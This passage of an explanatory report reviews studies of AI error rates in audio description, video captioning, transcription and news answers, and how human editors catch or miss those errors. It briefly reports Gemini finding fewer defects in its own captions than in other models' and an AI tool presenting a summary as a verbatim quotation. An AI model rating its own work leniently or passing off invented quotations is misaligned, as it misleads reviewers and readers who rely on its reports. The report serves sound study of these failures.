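*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) compared two AI systems with professional describers on five films in Italian and five in German. In both systems, a video-language model wrote a detailed English description of each passage, helped by software that matched faces with photographs of the cast. A language model then condensed the description into Italian or German, within a word limit based on the time available. One system used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both steps, and the other used two much smaller open models from the Qwen family. SWISS TXT, a subsidiary of the Swiss public broadcaster, had already produced the human descriptions.

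One professional describer for each language judged 240 descriptions from each source, viewing them in groups of three alongside the film clip. The raters did not know who or what had written each description, or that people had written some of them. They gave each description up to five stars and chose from 24 error labels, which cover content, characters, language, and how well a description connects with the previous one.

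| Source | Italian: errors per description | Italian: average stars | German: errors per description | German: average stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human describers | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The Italian rater never gave five stars, so 3.3 is a high score from that rater. The German average of 4.1 for human work appears to include 32 passages that translated dialogue instead of describing pictures, though the researchers meant to exclude them. Without those passages, the individual ratings average 4.5.

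Each language had only one rater, so a stricter Italian rater could be the whole reason the Italian descriptions seem so much worse than the German ones. Strictness has less effect on the label "wrong action". The published shares imply that GPT-4o's Italian descriptions contained 62 wrong actions and its German ones 59, or about one for every four descriptions in each language. The human describers made 7 in 240 Italian descriptions and 4 in 208 German ones. The raters often applied this label differently when they judged some descriptions a second time, so the counts are approximate, but the gap between GPT-4o and the humans is far too wide to be explained by this inconsistency. The humans' most common errors were in grammar and fluency, which a blind listener can at least notice.

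Both raters came from SWISS TXT, and the error labels follow its guidelines, so the raters may have preferred its house style. Neither had worked on these films.

Some errors lowered ratings much more than others. In German, a wrong action lowered a description's rating by 1.73 stars on average. Leaving out on-screen text lowered ratings least in both languages, by 0.57 stars in German and 0.32 in Italian. Rios and colleagues note that how much this omission matters depends on how relevant the text is to the plot. A description of the library item could leave out the word ARCHIVE and still get a good rating from someone who saw only that clip.

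Which system looks better depends on whether errors are counted per description or per amount of text. Qwen's descriptions were more than 40% longer than the human ones, while GPT-4o's were 5% shorter in Italian and 20% shorter in German. Dividing errors by relative length reverses the systems' order. For the amount of text in an average human description, GPT-4o made roughly 1.4 errors in German and 2.7 in Italian, while Qwen made roughly 1.1 and 2.4. Qwen's extra length is itself a fault, since the text must fit between lines of dialogue, but an editor who trimmed both to fit might find less difference between them than the table suggests.

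### Captions that people corrected

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models by recording how people corrected their captions. Six models captioned 196 clips, most about ten seconds long, without sound. Each model wrote a one-paragraph overview of the clip and a separate timeline that described the camera and the scene in each of about four time windows. Twenty-one trained annotators watched the clips, accepted or rewrote each text, and labelled what was wrong with those they rejected. A second person checked every annotation but could see the first person's verdict, so the second check was not independent.

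In the table below, the first and last columns cover the 172 clips for which all six models had a verdict. The other columns cover all captions. The error columns show the share of captions with at least one error of that type in the timeline. "Timing" errors are windows that merged separate events or began and ended in the wrong places. A caption counts as a near-total rewrite if the annotator had to replace most of the text in at least one window.

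| Model | Overview accepted | Factual error | Omission | Timing | Near-total rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 24.9% | 16.6% | 12.4% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 36.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8% | 32.1% | 19.5% | 17.9% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 19.3% | 6.8% | 14.0% |

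The bottom two models have acceptance rates too close to rank reliably, but they fail in nearly opposite ways. Qwen3.8-27B made the most factual errors of the six models but was the best at placing events in time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most omissions and the worst timing, and wrote the shortest captions. Acceptance rates alone would not tell a newsroom whether its editors would spend more time correcting claims or adding missing events. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked second for accepted overviews but needed near-total rewrites almost three times as often as Qwen3.8-Max.

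One rewrite shows how a misreading can lead a model to invent details. In a household clip of one person wiping a tiled wall, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person's two hands for two people and described them squeezing and twisting a piece of fabric together. Measuring severity by the size of the correction works here, but it would class the change from "hands" to "snatches" in the library draft as minor, a problem the researchers acknowledge.

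The annotators found factual errors in 23.3% of overviews and 33.9% of timelines. They found camera errors, such as describing a moving camera as a moving object, in 2.7% of overviews and 12.8% of timelines. The timelines have more room for error because they contain more text and have a separate field for the camera. An error in one does not prove that the annotator missed the same error in the other. Two newsrooms using the same model could report very different error rates if one checks summaries and the other checks detailed logs.

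The person checking also affects the rate. Khedia and colleagues found that, after allowing for chance, rejection rates varied about as much between annotators as between models, with standard deviations of 7.3 and 7.1 percentage points. Part of the variation between annotators may be because they did not all see the same mix of clips.

Across the six models, the correlation between omissions and factual errors in the timelines was almost zero, so models that left out less did not tend to make up more. Models that wrote longer overviews also did not have more of them rejected. A longer draft can therefore raise recall without inventions like those in the library example, although six models are too few to settle the question.

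Among rejected windows, those with an omission were much less likely to have a factual error, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers included the accepted windows. It arose because annotators rejected a window only if it had some error, so a rejected window without an omission must have had another fault. Anyone who logs only faulty drafts could find the same false trade-off between omissions and factual errors.

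Automatic scoring was little help in finding the faulty captions. BLEU-4, a common measure of how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts, scored an accepted overview above a rejected one only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to watch the clips and list defects, reached 56%. It also found fewer defects in its own captions than in those of other models. Error rates based on either method need checking against human judgements before an editor relies on them.

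### Invented speech in transcripts

Tests on silent clips cannot measure errors in transcripts, which many summarising and editing systems depend on. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper and found that about 1% of its transcriptions of audio segments contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false claims about a person. Inventions were more common for people whose speech contained longer pauses, including people with aphasia, a language disorder.

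A rate of 1% per segment can be high for a whole recording. If an interview has 60 segments and each independently has a 1% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

The figure applies to Whisper as it was when the researchers tested it, not to a transcript made with another system in late 2026. An editor can still use the calculation with a current error rate, if that rate is for segments of similar length.

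### Answers to news questions

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a large study led by the BBC. The study tested AI assistants that answered written questions about the news, not systems that watch footage, so its percentages are not error rates for video summaries or recaps. They do show how often AI products misstate or wrongly attribute news, and a system that writes narration for a news video could make the same kinds of errors.

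Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June 2025. They asked more than 3,000 questions, but the main results come from 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. Journalists judged that 45% of these answers had at least one significant issue. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31%, with accuracy in 20% and with context in 14%. When they counted lesser issues too, 81% of the answers had some fault.

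The headline of EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) presents the whole 45% as misrepresentation, but that figure includes answers that gave no sources, even if what they stated was correct. The 20% figure is a closer measure of how often the content was seriously wrong.

Gemini considerably raised the overall rate of significant issues. It had them in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%. The four were similar on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Rates also varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of those about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. The assistants did badly on stories whose facts changed quickly, which make up much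 of a newsroom's work.

Direct quotations are especially relevant to video, where they may appear on screen or in the narration. Of 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quoted words or their attribution. For instance, in an answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Copilot had the lowest error rate, at 4%, but also quoted people least often.

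The BBC ran an earlier round in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists judged answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. A fair comparison uses only the BBC's own answers from each round, 362 in the first and 237 in the second. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. With samples of that size, the first fall is unlikely to be chance, but the second could be. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. The BBC had also moved from paid to free versions of some assistants, which may have hidden some progress.

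The EBU said at the time that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. The following summer, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results in its report on an EBU event.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer, narrower test with 30 questions based on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots correctly rejected the claims about three-quarters of the time. Comparing the other quarter with the EBU's 20% or 45% would not show whether chatbots have improved or got worse, because NPR based its questions on falsehoods, while the EBU's came from ordinary audience members.

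### Estimates for the models of late 2026

Of these evaluations, only the caption study tested video-language models current in 2026, and none of the six models it tested came from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than a quarter of the best model's overviews needed correction, but many corrections were small. If a caption counts as faulty only when the annotator changed at least 16 words, the rate falls to 7.3% for Qwen3.8-Max and 16.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate of the six.

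These rates don't extend easily to longer footage. A two-minute news item contains 12 ten-second passages. If a model described each one correctly 72.7% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 12 right only about 2% of the time. But errors tend to cluster in difficult footage, and a summary of the whole item would leave out most of the detail that annotators checked in the short clips. A summary also has to connect events across the item, and ten-second clips hardly test that ability. Annotators found errors in the order or timing of events in only 1% of the timelines, but that figure may be low largely because the clips were so short.

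For audio description, Rios and colleagues point out that newer releases have already replaced the models they tested. The newer models may well be better, but to match the human describers on wrong actions, a successor to GPT-4o would have to make about 90% fewer of these errors than GPT-4o did. Benchmark scores can't substitute for the missing error rates of newer models, because the benchmark clips are deliberately difficult.

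A newsroom can instead measure the rate for its own model and footage, but a small test proves little. If an editor checks n randomly chosen drafts and finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is about 14% for 20 drafts, the number in an audit of crash-video summaries described in the next section but one, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. The test also has to include the kinds of footage that the newsroom uses. In the caption study, Qwen3.8-27B's overviews needed correction for 26.3% of clips from a camera on a tripod and 52.4% of handheld clips, so a clean result on studio recordings would say little about video that viewers send in from their phones.

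## What editors and describers catch and miss

An error rate measures the errors in a draft before anyone reviews it. The number that reach the audience also depends on the catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. Suppose a draft about the library item says that the woman "hands" the steward her petition, reports a vote that never took place, wrongly dates the library's opening to 1968, and presents the old shot of the children as current. An editor who removes the vote and the opening date has a catch rate of 50%, but the draft still obscures the confrontation and misdates its last shot.

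Reviewers may catch few errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for contrary evidence. But a missed error doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer may have had no time or no access to the footage, or the error may be hard for anyone to see. To show that the machine's draft caused the misses, researchers have to compare how people handle the same material with and without it.

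### Why published mistakes give no catch rate

In January 2025 Bloomberg News began putting AI-generated summaries on its articles. By late March, The Washington Times (2025) could find at least 20 that Bloomberg had removed after publication. A count like this depends on three numbers that outsiders rarely know:

$$K = E\,(1-c)\,d$$

K is the number of errors that become public, E the number in the drafts, c the catch rate, and d the share of published errors that somebody notices and reports. The table shows three invented newsrooms, each with 20 known errors.

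| Errors in drafts | Caught before publication | Published | Noticed later | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 400 | 40 | 360 | 20 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1,960 | 40 | 20 | 98% |

Newsrooms have little reason to announce errors they fixed before publication, so these errors usually go unreported. The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of AI failures in journalism, and *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) mentions that commissioning editors sometimes expose a fake AI-assisted author before publication. Nobody knows how many such cases never became public. The Norwegian newsrooms described in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) have a person check every story, but a newsroom can do that and still not know what share of the errors those checks find.

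To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which errors are in the draft before the reviewer starts, either by planting them or by having an expert list them. Few studies of media work have done this. One of the two studies described next recorded what an editor found after a first person had finished, and the other logged every change people made to a draft.

### Lines that journalists spoke on camera

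*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* describes a small newsroom that researchers set up for 14 weeks, with five student journalists and a faculty member as editor. The students used ReelFramer, a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4 turns a published article into characters, a premise and a script for a short role-play video. The students chose and edited scripts, then acted them out and filmed the result. The tool works from articles rather than footage, so the study concerns how people check scripts and narration.

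The students made 26 reels, 20 of them with the tool. The editor reviewed the first version of each and called a problem major if it required reshooting the whole reel and minor if it required reshooting part. Only three reels were ready as submitted. She traced 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI tool. The students had accepted all 26 of these errors. They had to speak the lines on camera, so they can hardly have overlooked them.

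One script included the phrase "a little bird told me", a poor way to attribute information in a news report. When the editor asked students why they had kept phrases like this, the typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists did little better in a four-week follow-up. Their six reels had six major problems and eight minor ones, of which four major and five minor came from the tool. In one reel, a character offered to start "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

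The researchers think journalists treat the tool as the expert when they work in an unfamiliar form. Role-play videos were new to these journalists, so they may not have known whether a line that sounded odd was normal for the genre. A reporter checking an AI description of a surgical procedure or a rugby match could have a similar problem.

However, a second person, the editor, found these errors before publication. She had not chosen or rehearsed the scripts, and she judged each reel by whether it worked as news. Her comments also taught the creators what to look for. Both professionals submitted a third reel that needed no changes, and two of the students reached that point by their sixth, but another student's fifth reel still needed a complete reshoot.

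The figure of 11 out of 15 is better evidence that journalists accept weak writing than that they accept untrue claims, because most of the problems were matters of tone, length or wording. The most common major fault was a script that sounded too positive or promotional. Of the 26 problems traced to the tool, two were reels with too few facts and two were unclear or missing facts. None of the researchers' categories is specifically for false statements.

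The attribution of errors to AI also needs care. If a student edited a faulty passage that the tool had drafted, the editor still counted the fault as the tool's. Students used the tool for 20 of the 26 reels, so most faults would probably have started in its drafts even if it wrote no worse than they did. A separate reel-by-reel count in the paper adds up to 39 errors instead of 34, but the tool's share is almost the same (77% compared with 76%).

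Most importantly, nobody counted the errors that the students had removed. They reported rewriting about half of each AI script, partly for accuracy and clarity, so they must have caught some. Their catch rate for the tool's errors would be 50% if they removed another 26, and 90% if they removed 234. The editor's catch rate is also unknown, because no one checked the 16 published reels for errors she had missed. The study also didn't test whether students would have queried "a little bird told me" if a classmate had written it, the comparison that would separate automation bias from inexperience.

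A second reader doesn't always find the problem. The US newspaper group McClatchy uses a tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences, and the original reporters check the new versions. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes one such article in the *Sacramento Bee*, in which a sentence ran together the experiences of different women who had accused a politician of harming them. The reporters had approved the article. After publication, the paper removed the sentence without a correction. A McClatchy executive maintained that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had only thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. Even on that account, the reporters, who knew the story best, had approved a sentence that an editor thought was not clear enough to print.

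### Describers with a good draft and a poor one

Do and colleagues came closer to measuring a catch rate, because they kept the AI drafts and logged what people did to them. They recruited 30 people aged 22 to 35 on a university campus, none of whom had written audio description before. Each read guidelines, watched an hour of recordings of a professional at work, then described five videos of about two minutes each: two cooking videos, a clip from the animated film *Tangled*, a neuroscience lesson and an origami tutorial.

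Every participant described a cooking video from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four videos. Two of those drafts came from the simple prompt "describe the scene", and two came from GenAD, which uses a much more detailed prompt. A professional describer who reviewed samples thought most of the GenAD descriptions were useful and could be corrected in place, but found the simple-prompt descriptions so crowded and overlapping that it was impractical to judge them one by one.

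| | From scratch | Simple prompt | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 38 min | 31 min | 14 min |
| Reported workload, easier videos (0–100) | 42 | 37 | 29 |
| Descriptions deleted, all sessions | – | 664 | 55 |
| Average share of the draft kept | – | 67% | 93% |
| Editors who added a missing recipe step | 14 of 16 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

The share kept is a score that combines wording, timing, the choice to pause the video, and voice. It measures how much people changed, but it is a weak measure of whether they changed the right things. For example, correcting "45 degrees" to "90 degrees" barely changes the score.

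Participants were good at removing clutter. In both conditions, more than four-fifths of the deletions removed a description that repeated one nearby. Participants also split and merged descriptions, moved them to match the action, and added events missing from the draft, most of them in the *Tangled* clip. But only 19 of the 719 deletions removed a description because it was untrue, and all 19 were in the poorer draft of the origami video.

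Editors left some false statements in the drafts. The GenAD draft for the origami video told listeners to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video shows a 90-degree turn. One of 13 editors corrected it, so the other 12 versions would still have misled a blind listener trying to fold the fish. In the neuroscience lesson, the draft misidentified the part of a neuron inside a hand-drawn circle. Two of 15 editors changed that description, one of them only by deleting the word "center". The catch rates for these two errors were about 8% and 13%, though with so few editors the true rates could be a good deal higher.

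Editors who fixed one problem in a sentence could still miss another. In the *Tangled* clip, one participant added that the character was hiding behind some clothes, a detail missing from the draft, but kept the draft's vague term "the woman" for Rapunzel. Do and colleagues regard this as anchoring, in which existing wording shapes what an editor writes next.

Editing also introduced errors. The software's draft for one cooking video mentioned "chili sauce", a detail from the video's YouTube page, which the editors couldn't see. One participant changed it to ketchup. The footage shows only a red sauce, so it doesn't support either description. A catch rate doesn't include errors that reviewers introduce, so a newsroom that measures its reviewers would need to count them separately.

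The last row of the table concerns a cooking video that displayed the instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both AI drafts left out. Of the people who wrote from scratch, 14 of 16 included it, so it was easy enough to see. Only 6 of the 14 who started from a draft did. The most likely explanation is that people with a draft checked whether it was right instead of working out for themselves what the video showed, and nothing in the draft mentioned baking powder. The researchers chose this example after seeing the edits, and it covers one instruction in one video, so it strongly suggests that drafts make omissions harder to catch but doesn't show how often this happens.

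The study didn't measure vigilance, so it is hard to tell whether the better draft lowered it. Editors spent less than half as long on GenAD drafts as on the poorer ones and left most of the text alone. They may have stopped looking for errors, or there may have been less to fix. They were often right to leave the text alone. For example, all 14 people who edited one GenAD draft kept its statement that Rapunzel wedges a green chair against a door handle, which is a plain description of something on screen.

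Five of the eight editors with the GenAD draft restored the missing baking powder step, compared with one of the six with the poorer draft. This counts against the simple idea that a better draft makes people careless. The poorer draft needed so many deletions and rewrites that people may have had little attention left for what was missing. Still, the wrong angle and the misplaced circle suggest that people can miss errors in a good draft even when the rest of their work is useful. To test whether a better draft makes people check less carefully, researchers could plant the same false statement in a good draft and a poor one, then compare how many people correct it and how often they replay the scene first.

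Eight participants said a draft helped them notice things they might have missed, while one preferred to work without one to avoid "bias for observation". The researchers have not yet tested the finished descriptions on blind listeners.

### What makes people check at all

Both of these studies gave people a task and a reason to take care. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked what people do in ordinary life. The team, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people chosen to represent the US population in May 2025. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

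People answered an open question about whether, why and how they check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, but only 13% wrote that they always do. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine, a website or the tool's own references. More may do this than mentioned it, because people answered in their own words. But people also tend to overstate habits they think they should have, and "checking" included reading a text for grammar and tone.

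People's reasons for not checking were mostly sensible on their own terms. Some used AI only for entertainment. Others checked at first, found few problems and gradually stopped, as one might expect if automation bias develops in people who use a good tool. One respondent explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," and editors have the same reason not to check when their newsroom buys software to save time.

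About one in nine respondents said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people with this habit may skip the check when the output contains only hard-to-spot errors. In the audio description study, for example, "Turn the paper 45 degrees" looks like a normal origami instruction, so a person who waits for something odd will not replay that part of the video.

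The survey asked members of the public, not editors, about all kinds of AI output. It measured how often people say they check that output, but not how often they find errors. It is also more than a year old, and habits may have changed as more people use these tools.

### A quotation that nobody had spoken

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* published an article about Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, securing a majority. It quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a speech in March, but he had not said those words. *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the article also ran in print, on page A7.

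In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the paper's editors explained that the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that the AI had rendered as a quotation. They added, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." The corrected article quotes an April speech in which, according to the note, Poilievre did not call such politicians turncoats. A spokesperson told the Canadian magazine *The Walrus* that the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, and that the tool had returned links to a video of a speech along with what it presented as transcribed quotations from it (Cyca, 2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*).

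The reporter had a link to the footage, and playing the speech and listening for the quoted sentence would have exposed the error. Rereading the quotation could not, because it was a fluent summary of roughly what Poilievre was known to think, and its accuracy made it easier to mistake for his words. The link may also have made the quotation more convincing, since a source next to a claim looks like proof even if nobody has opened it.

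A reader checked his March speeches for the quotation and couldn't find it. The day after publication, she asked the reporter on the social network Bluesky where it came from. The correction followed on 1 May, more than two weeks later. The spokesperson attributed the delay to the reporter not being a regular Bluesky user.

The paper's policy, as Cyca quotes it, requires editors to review any work that involves generative AI. Neither statement covers what the editors of this article knew. If they saw only the finished copy, they saw a quotation from a senior colleague, with no sign that software had supplied it. In the student newsroom, by contrast, the editor knew that most of the scripts began with the tool. The researchers there suggest tracking which text is AI-generated, so that editors know where to focus.

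Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that the US news site tried using AI to write its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories, and that an error got past safeguards designed for the purpose. The site's *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* names summarisation as the initial potential use of AI. There seems to be no public correction from the site that identifies the error or the step at which someone could have caught it. The case shows that a reviewed summary can still be published with an error, even if it takes only a minute to read, but it doesn't show how many errors the safeguards stopped.

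### The errors that get through

Reviewers in these cases usually fixed faults that were visible on the page or irritating to listen to. They deleted repetition, moved badly timed descriptions and rewrote clumsy sentences. The frog in the Utah police draft was another such fault. The errors that survived tended to be plausible and well written, and many were small. Correcting a number or a verb looks like a minor edit, so a reviewer with limited time may leave it until last, even if a listener needs the number to fold the paper or the verb hides a confrontation.

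Attribution errors are especially easy to miss because each part of the sentence is familiar. Poilievre did oppose the defections, and the women in the *Sacramento Bee* article had made their accusations. A reviewer who recognises the substance may not check whether the person named said those words. In a video, an AI system could make the same error by attributing the reporter's line to the council leader, and the editor might accept it because someone in the item did say it.

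Nothing in a draft alerts the reviewer to an omission, as with the missing baking powder. A reviewer may even come to remember the footage as the draft describes it, a risk discussed in the next section.

Adding another reviewer of the same kind helps less than one might hope with errors like these. If each novice has a 1 in 13 chance of noticing the wrong angle, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers notices is

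$$1 - \left(\frac{12}{13}\right)^{n}$$

This gives about 15% for two reviewers and 55% for ten. They would probably do worse, because novices tend to miss the same errors. Thirteen of 15 novices missed the misplaced circle on the neuron, but the professional describer who reviewed the draft caught it.

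## How a wrong summary changes what a reviewer remembers

An editor who watched the library item on Monday may receive a draft about it on Wednesday and check the draft from memory. If the draft wrongly says that the woman handed her petition to the steward, the editor may begin to remember a handover. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. False information that people encounter after an event makes their later reports of it less accurate. Automation bias already makes the editor less likely to look for contrary evidence, and if the editor checks only against memory, the misinformation effect can leave none to find.

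### The experiments with road signs

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Viewers gave higher speeds when the question said that the cars "smashed" into each other than when it said "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". A week later, those who had been asked about cars that "smashed" were more likely to report broken glass, although the film showed none. The questions differed by one verb, as would two summaries of the same footage if one said "hands" and the other said "snatches".

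Four years later, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns tested memory for a single object, as SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts. Participants watched slides of an accident between a car and a pedestrian at a junction. Some then received accurate information about what they had seen, while others received misleading information that changed a stop sign to a yield sign (the American give-way sign) or the reverse. The misled participants did worse on later recognition tests. The swap went in both directions, so a general tendency to choose stop signs could not explain the result.

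The series had five experiments and a pilot, with a total of 1,242 participants. Misleading information impaired memory more when it came just before the test than when it came immediately after the slides, probably because participants' memory of the sign had faded by the time of the test and the false detail was fresh. Reviewers are often in the same position, since they read the draft last and approve it straight away.

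### What two models left out of a crash

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) used the road signs again, but replaced the misleading information with AI summaries. They first measured how accurately models summarise a crash. Their two 25-second animated clips came from the game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The only meaningful difference is that one clip has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

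According to SmarterArticles, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised the two clips five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral text of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. Every summary contained errors, from seven in the best to 21 in the worst. The researchers had identified 19 central details, as TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports, and the average summary left out 51.6% of them, or about ten. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. The 51.6% average understates how badly the summaries failed, because it gives the collision the same weight as every other detail.

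Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* gives the results for each model:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Central details omitted, on average | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Summaries with a critical inaccuracy | 30% | 100% |
| Summaries with an invention | 70% | 50% |

Gemini tended to misread the direction of a turn or the order of events, while ChatGPT more often invented reckless driving, extra vehicles and other details. One summary described the pedestrian as shifting position slightly without entering the road.

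The summaries averaged about 305 words, or 12 for every second of footage, so lack of space cannot explain the missing collision. The 300-word minimum may even have encouraged padding. Sparse sampling is not a convincing explanation either, because software that takes one frame a second could miss the impact but would probably catch the pedestrian on the ground, which 18 of the summaries also left out. The models may have relied on a learned expectation that cars turn and pedestrians wait, but the researchers counted and classified the errors without testing what caused them.

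Nineteen failures in 20 summaries would imply a true failure rate of at least 75%, at 95% confidence, if the summaries were independent samples. But they all describe nearly the same scene, so that figure applies only to two models and one animated crash. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is also small and from an older generation. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single prompt and a modest number of summaries limits how far the results generalise. Even so, a newsroom should not assume that a model will report the main event of a clip just because the event is obvious to a person.

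### The memory test

In the second part of the study, 331 people recruited through the online platform Prolific watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a 21-sentence ChatGPT summary of it. Each sentence had its own page, and readers had to wait at least a second before moving on, so they could not skim the text as a busy editor might. For half of the participants, the summary named the sign they had seen, and for the other half it named the other sign. They then answered 12 two-option questions. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that the researchers told them to rely on their memory of the video and not on the summary.

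The analysis covered the 328 people who passed the attention checks. Of those who had read about the right sign, 83.6% identified it correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read about the wrong one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Of all participants, 96.6% knew whether the scene took place by day or at night, so they had not forgotten the whole clip.

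The researchers, not ChatGPT, introduced the wrong sign. SmarterArticles explains that they removed sentences about the details that differed between the clips and inserted AI-written text from other outputs. Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* also reports that they changed the sign themselves. This gave them control over what participants read, but it means that the two halves of the study concern different errors. The models' most serious error was omitting the collision, whereas the memory test replaced one plausible detail with another. Someone who has watched a car hit a person may well notice that a summary leaves it out, but the experiment did not test this.

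### Changed memories or borrowed answers

Some reports overstate the study's results. In the misled group, 55% chose the wrong sign, and some of them may have guessed. They make up about 28% of the whole sample, not more than half, as TecnoAndroid writes. Participants took the test right after reading, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts, though TecnoAndroid calls it permanent. SmarterArticles describes 44.8% as worse than a coin toss, but with about 164 people in the group, the margin of error is nearly eight points either way, and 50% is well within that range.

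The 39-point gap also combines the harm from the misleading summary with any help from the accurate one. The comparison group had just read the right answer, which probably told some people about a sign they had forgotten or never noticed. A third group, reading a summary that left out the sign, would have shown the size of each effect.

It is even possible that nobody's memory changed. Suppose that a share r of participants remembered the sign whatever they read, and that everyone else chose the sign in the summary with probability s. The results then give two equations:

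$$r + (1-r)\,s = 0.836 \qquad r + (1-r)(1-s) = 0.448$$

Adding them gives 1 + r = 1.284, so r is about 0.28 and s is about 0.77. The same scores would appear if 28% of people remembered the sign and the other 72%, who perhaps never noticed it, went along with the text about three times in four. They would also appear if many people had remembered the sign correctly until they read the summary, so the two scores can't show which explanation is right. An "unsure" option would have helped, because people with no memory of the sign could have chosen it. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an earlier experiment with AI summaries of articles that offered this option.

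A reviewer may remember the wrong sign, or may never have noticed a sign and trust the text. This distinction matters more to psychologists than to editors, because the reviewer will approve the same false sentence in either case.

### Why the AI label gave little protection

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional human transcriber had, though all of them read text written by ChatGPT. Among participants given a misleading summary, 46.3% of those who believed an AI had written it identified the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person had, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 82 people, and the uncertainty in that difference is about 15 percentage points either way. The AI label could therefore have improved accuracy somewhat or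 reduced it slightly, but it did not come close to removing the effect of the misleading summary. People's trust in AI and their experience with chatbots also made no detectable difference.

Because the scores were similar, the study also gives no reason to think that AI text distorts memory more than human text does. A colleague's faulty notes could presumably have the same effect, but software can produce many more such notes, and a newsroom may send one with every clip.

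A label doesn't show which sentence is wrong, and it may not change readers' attitudes much either, because many are already sceptical. *First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries displayed beside user reviews. Participants ranked the summaries below the reviews and said they would side with the reviews if the two conflicted. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them above the reviews. The study concerned opinions rather than memories, so it only indirectly supports the point that people can distrust a source and still not notice its influence on them.

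### Earlier experiments at MIT

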